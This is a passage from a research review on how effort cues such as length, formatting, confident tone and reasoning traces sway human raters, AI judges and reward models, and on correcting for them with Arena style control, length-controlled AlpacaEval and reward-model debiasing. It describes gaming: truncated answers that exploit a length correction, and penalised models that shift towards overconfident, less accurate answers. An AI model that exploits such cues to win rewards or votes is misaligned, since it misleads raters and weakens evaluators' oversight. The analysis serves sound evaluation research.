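C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Xₖ is 1 when cue k is present. On the z scale, cue k changes the acceptance rate by uₖ for wrong answers and by uₖ + vₖ for correct ones. It therefore changes discrimination, d′, by vₖ and acceptance bias, c, by −(uₖ + vₖ/2). The full model should also include terms for differences between raters and between questions.

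If numbered steps raised false acceptance from 40% to 45% and correct acceptance from 60% to 65%, sensitivity (d′) would stay at about 0.51 while the criterion (c) fell from 0 to −0.13. The numbering would have made raters more lenient without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so removing it would lose no evidence about correctness. But if a visible reasoning trace raised correct acceptance from 60% to 70% and false acceptance only from 40% to 42%, hiding it would discard useful evidence.

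These estimates average over the other cues. A trace might help when the answer is short but overwhelm readers when the answer is long. Detecting a five-point difference between those two effects would take about four times as many judgments as detecting a five-point average effect.

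## Can statistics remove the effect of effort cues from existing ratings?

An experiment needs new ratings, but developers and leaderboard operators already have many votes from people who could see every cue. They usually correct these votes with regression adjustment, which estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equal on each cue.

### How Arena holds style equal

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, calls its version style control. The research group that started the site published the method in 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts each vote from the difference between two models' scores. Style control adds the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold phrases and lists:

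P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Here r_A and r_B are the models' scores, each z is the difference in one cue, and each γ is the coefficient for that cue. A program fits the scores and coefficients together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. If two answers match on all four cues, every z is zero and the predicted vote depends only on the scores. The scores therefore estimate how the models would compare with style held equal.

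To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference in tokens by the total for both answers, (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B). Twenty extra tokens therefore give 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40. LMSYS then standardises the result so that one unit of z is one standard deviation across the votes. It treats the other cues the same way.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reports a coefficient of 0.2381 for length. If two models are equally strong and the other cues are equal, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56 votes in 100, calculated as 1 / (1 + e^−0.2381). This adds about 41 points on the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One standard deviation more headers, lists or bold type changes the result of an otherwise even matchup by less than one vote in 100.

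*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer coefficients. In this project, ten AI agents each trained a language model, and people compared the models without knowing which was which. The agents then used the votes to train their models further, and people compared the new versions in a second round.

| Cue | Arena, 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
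|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena figures are imprecise because they come from only 795 and 1,096 votes. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.04 to 0.37, so the apparent rise in the second round could be chance. On Arena itself, LMArena (2025) found the coefficients fairly stable over time.

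The coefficients also don't measure what each cue does on its own. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to the model. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the regression splits their shared effect between the two coefficients. The combined correction is usually more reliable than its parts, because any effect wrongly attributed to one cue is mostly subtracted from another.

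Chen, Chiang and colleagues also added emoji and tone to their regression. A language model labelled the tone of each answer, from very negative to very positive. The coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone, about the same as for headers, and −0.0258 for a neutral tone. Emoji made almost no difference.

### What happens to the rankings

The regression can separate the effect of the model from the effect of length because no model always writes at the same length. In some battles the wordy model gives the shorter answer, and these show how it does without the advantage of length. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A's lead is 0.405 on the logistic scale. Subtracting 0.238 for length leaves 0.167, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

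When LMSYS first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth. After tone and emoji were added to the controls in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Controlling for a cue with a small coefficient can still change a model's rank substantially if the model uses that cue much more or less than other models do. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eighth, but controlling for formatting alone moved it to 11th.

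Style control can change a leaderboard more than this. The French site compar:IA also applies it by default. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared the site's live rankings in July 2026 with and without the control. Turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena also publishes unadjusted rankings for text, vision, search and document tasks, and its ranking code is public. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that unadjusted scores became the default for search in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

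In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections, for votes it collects by inserting comparisons into ordinary chats. In these comparisons, people favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

Position is a good target for this kind of correction. If a site places answers at random, the better one is no more likely to appear on the left, so correcting for position doesn't remove real differences in quality. The case for correcting the company effect is less clear. LMArena found that Gemini models did better in continued conversations when the earlier replies came from other Gemini models. People may have preferred a familiar style, or the models may have written better continuations of text like their own. Longer answers may likewise win because raters prefer length or because the answers are better.

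### The same correction for AI judges

Style control adapted an idea from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with 805 requests. GPT-4 Turbo serves as the judge and compares each model's answers with a fixed set of its own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They predicted the judge's choices with the formula

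P(model beats baseline) = logistic(m + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + w · d).

Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length has less effect. In the last term, d is how difficult the request is for the baseline, and w is how much that difficulty matters for this model. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win rates over all the requests.

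The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% when they told it to be concise. After adjustment, these win rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. Some of the remaining penalty for concise answers may be deserved, since a model trying to be brief can leave out useful information.

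Adjusting the AI judge's ranking for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). The increase suggests that the AI judge had relied on length more than human voters did. It doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is closer to the truth, because human voters may favour longer answers too.

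A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers nearly always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The model's win rate was 3.7% before adjustment and 25.9% after. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the adjusted figure to 12.2% but did not eliminate the gain.

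Newer benchmarks for AI judges still use the method. *Arena-Hard-v2* has a built-in option that adds relative length to its Bradley–Terry model, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes.

### When longer answers are better

The truncated answers fooled the regression because their length really did indicate their quality. The same error can occur without any attempt to cheat.

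In an invented example, raters compare two models, Terse and Wordy, in 200 battles. In 100 of them the answers are equally long, and each model wins 50. In the other 100, Wordy's answers are twice as long, and Wordy wins 70. The regression gives the two models equal scores and attributes all of Wordy's lead to length, with a coefficient of 0.85 per doubling of length. The table compares this result with the verdicts of experts who can check every answer, under three assumptions about the extra text.

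| | Extra text is padding | Extra text is partly useful | Extra text deserves every vote it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for Wordy at equal length | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Votes for Wordy when longer | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Wordy's win rate, unadjusted | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wordy's win rate, adjusted | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Battles in which experts prefer Wordy | 50% | 55% | 60% |
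| Result that matches the experts | Adjusted | Neither | Unadjusted |

If the extra text is padding, length is a pure confound and the adjustment gives the right answer, but if the extra text makes the answers better, the adjustment penalises Wordy for that improvement. The votes are identical in all three columns, so analysing the votes alone cannot show which column is true.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme example of the overlap between length and quality. Its researchers generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that people compared. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time. Because the better output was almost always longer, a regression could hardly separate the effect of quality on their choices from the effect of length.

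To isolate the effect of length, the researchers generated new, longer outputs to compare with the excellent originals and asked some of the same people to judge again. The comparison still did not isolate length, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and a rewritten one may differ in other ways.

Statisticians call the mistake in the last column over-adjustment, which means controlling for part of the effect they want to measure. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a real case outside preference voting. One training stage had shortened a model's answers about tenfold, and the researchers wanted to know how that stage affected disclosure, as measured by an automatic detector. When they controlled for length, the estimated effect changed direction. They concluded that they had over-adjusted, because the training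 had changed the length. They dropped the correction and instead compared answers by the length they had assigned.

A leaderboard faces the same difficulty, because the length of a model's answers is one of the things its developer chose.

### Do adjusted rankings agree better with other evidence?

If style only distorted the votes, removing its effect should bring a ranking closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this with about 127,000 French votes on 116 models. They compared the unadjusted ranking with one that controlled for formatting and another that also controlled for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The fuller adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places.

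Neither adjustment clearly improved agreement with tests of ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 with the formatting control and 0.64 with the fuller one. The formatting control slightly lowered the correlation for all seven benchmarks the researchers could use, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The index did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest on the live leaderboard.

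The benchmarks are an imperfect standard because they mostly test skills such as science and coding, while many people ask the site's models everyday questions. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that an adjusted ranking is closer to real ability. Models that people preferred also tended to use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60). Better models may write better-organised answers, or voters may reward formatting for its own sake.

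An adjusted score can also differ from what people would choose in practice. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra and a reference model from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored about the same after adjustment, at 1,061 and 1,054. But in a follow-up round that compared the two directly, the NVIDIA model won 39 of 65 battles and lost 18. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had equal length and formatting, whereas people judged the answers as written. The unadjusted result may be more relevant to someone choosing a chatbot to use as it is.

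A positive coefficient for length means only that longer answers won more often than the models' scores would predict. It doesn't show that length made anyone believe a wrong answer, because votes don't record whether answers were correct.

### What the formula misses

The regression corrects only for the cues it includes. Scale AI's terms include waiting time, but Arena's four do not. Any advantage or penalty for slow answers therefore stays in Arena's scores, except where delay correlates with length or formatting. A visible reasoning trace would also need its own term.

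Simple counts also describe layout poorly. Compar:IA's list count does not distinguish a numbered derivation from a bulleted list of restaurants, and it excludes an argument written with "first", "next" and "finally". A step-by-step layout can therefore influence votes without being counted as style.

Arena's formula also applies the same effect for a cue to every battle. On compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones. Bold type raised the odds by 16% when people voted after one question and by 3% when they voted after several. A single coefficient will therefore correct too much in some battles and too little in others.

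This may have affected the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained for *RSI Arena*. In the first round, the model's typical answer was 61 tokens long, and it came last even after adjustment, 207 points behind the NVIDIA model. In the second, its typical answer was 508 tokens long and the adjusted gap was 35 points. Perhaps the longer answers were better in substance, or perhaps the adjustment didn't remove the full effect of length because people disliked very short answers more than the formula allowed for.

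### Adding correct answers or random assignment

If developers know which answers are correct, they can add the difference in correctness between two answers to the regression. The length coefficient then estimates how votes vary with length when both answers are equally correct. Developers can also look at pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and compare how often the correct one wins when it is longer and when it is shorter. A large gap would suggest that length is misleading raters. The length coefficient may still reflect real differences in completeness or clarity, which correctness doesn't measure.

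Random assignment deals with the problem more directly. Suppose the developer pads randomly chosen answers from Wordy to double their length, and finds that the padded version beats the original in 60 votes out of 100. Padding is then worth 0.41 on the logistic scale. The developer can subtract this amount from Wordy's lead instead of the full 0.85 that the regression attributed to length. That leaves 0.44 in the battles where Wordy's answer was longer, or about 61 votes in 100. Averaging this with the 50% at equal length gives Wordy a corrected win rate of about 55%, which matches the middle column of the table.

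This works only if the padding sways raters as much as the length that adds no value in ordinary long answers. Obvious repetition may annoy raters, while irrelevant but impressive detail may win them over, so the experiment should test both.

Where no such experiment exists, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. If two models' order differs between the rankings, as it did for GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, readers can't tell from the votes alone which model gives better answers.

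## Can reward models be trained to ignore effort cues?

A model in training receives a single reward, so developers have to decide in advance how much a cue should count, whereas a leaderboard can show adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side. Most published methods deal with length. They usually make answers shorter, and AI judges often prefer the results, but researchers have rarely checked whether the trained model came to rely on another cue instead.

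### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest method charges the model for every token it writes:

reward = R − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

R is the reward model's score, and λ is the number of points deducted per 100 tokens. If λ is 4, another 100 tokens are worth writing only if they raise R by more than 4 points.

Choosing the size of the length penalty is difficult. In the earlier calculation, training raised average length by (b + ρs)/β standard deviations, where b is the reward model's bias towards length and ρs reflects how much better answers tend to be longer. A penalty of λ per standard deviation changes the rise to (b − λ + ρs)/β. Setting λ equal to b cancels the bias, but answers still grow if better answers are longer. A developer who raises the penalty until answers stop growing will set λ to b + ρs, which also penalizes useful length.

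A penalty can also leave other faults in place. In a 2025 study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Miao and colleagues re-tested the penalty Singhal and colleagues had used. The trained models' win rates still declined late in training, and example answers showed excessive refusals.

### Splitting length from quality

A second approach trains one part of the reward model to absorb the length bias, then discards that part. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trained two models together on the same human votes. The main model had seven billion parameters. To keep the second from learning anything subtler than length, it was given 560 million parameters, a higher learning rate and random noise in its input. The two models' outputs jointly predicted each vote, so training put less pressure on the main model to learn what the small one had already captured. Only the main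 model was then used for RLHF.

Human raters gave the resulting language model a 57.5% win rate against one trained in the ordinary way, counting ties as half. Its answers were about 15% shorter. But some length bias remained. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. The design also doesn't guarantee that the second model learns only length. At each of four model sizes, its accuracy in predicting votes was within a percentage point of the main model's, so it had probably learned more than length.

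ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a reward model with two output layers that read the same text. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and the developer keeps only the second. Lamparth and colleagues report that the remaining output had close to zero correlation with length, and that language models trained with it outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length.

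### Fitting the bias as a curve

A fixed penalty assumes that each extra token adds the same amount to the score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* drops this assumption. The method first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to match the pattern of that model's scores as closely as possible using only an answer's length. It then retrains the reward model to predict votes while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's output. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, which updates the small network's fit to length as the reward model changes.

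The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A penalty steep enough to cancel the initial rise would therefore lower the scores of long answers too much.

To compare methods, the researchers used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers. They trained a language model on the new labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without querying a reward model during training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The win rate measures how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than those of the model before this training, corrected for length.

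| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | Average answer (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 1,089 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 980 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 1,044 | 58.9% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 757 | 62.2% |

Bias fitting cut the gap between the two accuracy columns from 24 points to 8, with almost no change in overall accuracy, and made answers 30% shorter. But a smaller gap is an improvement only if length is a weak indicator of quality.

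### Training pairs that differ in one cue

Another way to correct a reward model is to train it on examples in which the answer with the cue isn't preferred. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tries this for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, after comparing human and model preferences. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to 100 questions, with the answers in each pair differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

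The four reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on an average of 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only 12.6% for structure, because people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did. The models' preference for lists was therefore not simply a machine error. In a sample of their training data, human raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured.

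To correct the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. After training on these pairs, the models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

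The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection. This is likely, because the added feature always appears in the losing answer. A reward model can learn from such pairs to penalize lists, when the aim was to stop lists from affecting its scores. Adding lists to an equal number of winning answers should reduce the problem.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) uses a more varied set, in which some pairs have similar content but different lengths and others have similar lengths but different content. After RLHF with the corrected reward model, answers were shorter and, according to Lamparth and colleagues, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19% to 37%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested only the reward models, so it can't show how a language model trained with them would behave.

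### Letting the question decide

None of these methods accounts for whether a question needs a long answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, start from ODIN's two outputs but keep the one for length. They add a component that adjusts how much length counts based on the question. The reward model can then reward length more for a request for a detailed guide than for a request for a date.

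Lamparth and colleagues summarise the comparison with ordinary RLHF, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. GPT-4o was the judge, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Wins | Losses | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the training data by length | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| ODIN | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Length weighted by question | 37% | 28% | 228 |

The method with the shortest answers did worst, and its answers were shorter than the 198-token average of the model before RLHF. Data balancing and ODIN both also more than doubled the reward model's errors on questions where raters had preferred the longer answer. The comparison used only one training run per method, and ODIN might have done better at a matched length.

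### When removing one cue strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a successful correction for length can still leave the trained model exploiting something else, which they call reward bias substitution. They write the basic correction as

M(R) = R − g·φ.

Here φ is the targeted feature, such as length, and g is the reward's measured reliance on it. A developer estimates g by regressing the reward on length and the other measured features over a fixed set of answers. After the subtraction, the same regression on the same answers gives a coefficient of exactly zero for length and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so a check for length bias on those answers will pass by construction.

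Training then produces new answers, in which the features may be correlated differently. For example, if a model tends to hedge when it writes at length, penalising length will also favour answers with less hedging, even if nobody meant to reward confidence.

We can apply the formulas from their proof to an invented case in which the reward rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation of length, β is 0.1, and the correction completely removes length's contribution. Average length then falls by two standard deviations compared with training on the uncorrected reward. The changes in confidence and true quality depend on how each correlates with length in the model's answers before training. The two columns before the outcome are in standard deviations.

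| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

All four rows can share the same reward model, correction and fixed test answers, and differ only in the starting model. Every score calculated from those answers will then be identical, even if the tester knows the true quality of each one. A test on fixed data therefore can't distinguish a removed bias from a displaced one.

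Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem when they re-tested two published corrections. They generated 64 answers to each question and had five reward models pick the best. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Across the pooled answers to all AlpacaEval questions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model has to choose between answers to the same question, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three reward models, the correlation changed from positive to negative. On school mathematics, one reward model picked a correct answer 67.9% of the time after the correction, down from 71.5%.

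The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. It improved AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

### Shorter answers, more overconfidence

To look for substitution during training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a recent reward model and the length penalty described above. They did four training runs at each of three penalty settings, 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. They measured each trained model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and states how likely it is to be right.

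| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held. But with the larger penalty, free-form accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 4. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones (lower AUC). RLHF without a penalty caused none of these changes. The penalty did not significantly change whether the model abandoned its answers when a user objected.

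The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that the reward came to depend less on length and more on confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues did not test the shift towards confidence directly, but infer it from earlier findings that models write more when uncertain and that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers. They also did not check whether the penalised model refused more questions, although they think this unlikely.

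The larger penalty, 8, was also strong. It made the average answer 22 tokens shorter than before training, whereas training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens. Developers of a real system might choose a gentler setting, but at a penalty of 4 the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to establish with four runs. Even at 8, the 95% interval for free-form accuracy was 29% to 52%. All the runs used the same starting model, reward model and training questions.

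### What would count as success

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test above. Twelve reported better results but tracked too few other features. These twelve include the work of Shen and colleagues, ODIN, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* and *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the trained model's quality. Some of these methods may well have succeeded, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

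The recommended checks are practical, though they cost more than scoring a fixed benchmark:

- Use the corrected reward model to select answers or run a short training session, then compare the results with those from the uncorrected one. A judge that does not share the reward's criteria should assess quality.
- Measure at least length, confidence and flattery in the new answers, whichever one the correction targets. Formatting and hedging are further candidates.
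- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Report how far the reward scores spread before and after the correction, because the scale of the reward affects training.
- If quality does not improve, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them helps, the original was too strong. If none does, it probably removed something useful.
- Fit the correction on data from different kinds of raters, such as people and AI judges, and see whether the outcome changes.

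Even a model that passes has shown no substitution only among the features the developer measured.

### Which effort cues could take over?

Confident tone is the most plausible replacement for length as a cue. Lamparth and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with higher stated confidence. They also cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. If a length penalty made answers sound more confident, raters could accept more wrong ones.

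The evidence for a switch from length to any other effort cue is much thinner.

| Possible replacement | What researchers have measured | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | One model's stated confidence rose slightly under a strong length penalty | Penalised models also sound more certain in ordinary prose |
| Displayed self-checking | Phrases such as "wait, let me think" sway reasoning models acting as judges | A length penalty makes models use such phrases more |
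| Headings, bold type and lists | Several reward models favour bold type or lists when the content is the same | A length penalty makes models use more formatting |

The formulas behind the invented case give some reason to doubt the last two. Under these formulas, suppressing length strengthens another cue only if that cue is more common in the starting model's shorter answers. Headings and repeated checks usually go with longer answers, so a length penalty should make them rarer than they would be without it. The model may still use more of them than before training, because they are still rewarded. But real reward models are not linear, and a phrase such as "I have double-checked this" adds only a few tokens, so a model could learn to include it in a short answer.

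A developer could test this by training the same model with and without a length penalty, then counting hedges, headings and claims to have checked the work in each version's answers. Raters could also judge both versions' answers to questions with known solutions. If they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from the version trained with the penalty, its shorter answers would be more misleading, whichever cue was responsible.

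Visible reasoning has received far less attention. Every method described here for training reward models targets length or another property of the answer, and none tests whether the reward model scores an answer higher because it displays a trace. Researchers could adapt training pairs by attaching traces from similar problems to equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The reward model should then learn not to reward the mere presence of a trace, while other pairs with genuine traces could teach it to use their content.

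Penalising length is riskier for traces than for answers, because a reasoning model uses the trace to work out its answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2026 work by Yuan and colleagues in which penalising the length of reasoning throughout training harmed performance. If the reward model scores only the final answer, the reasoning model can reason for as long as it needs without earning credit for looking thorough.
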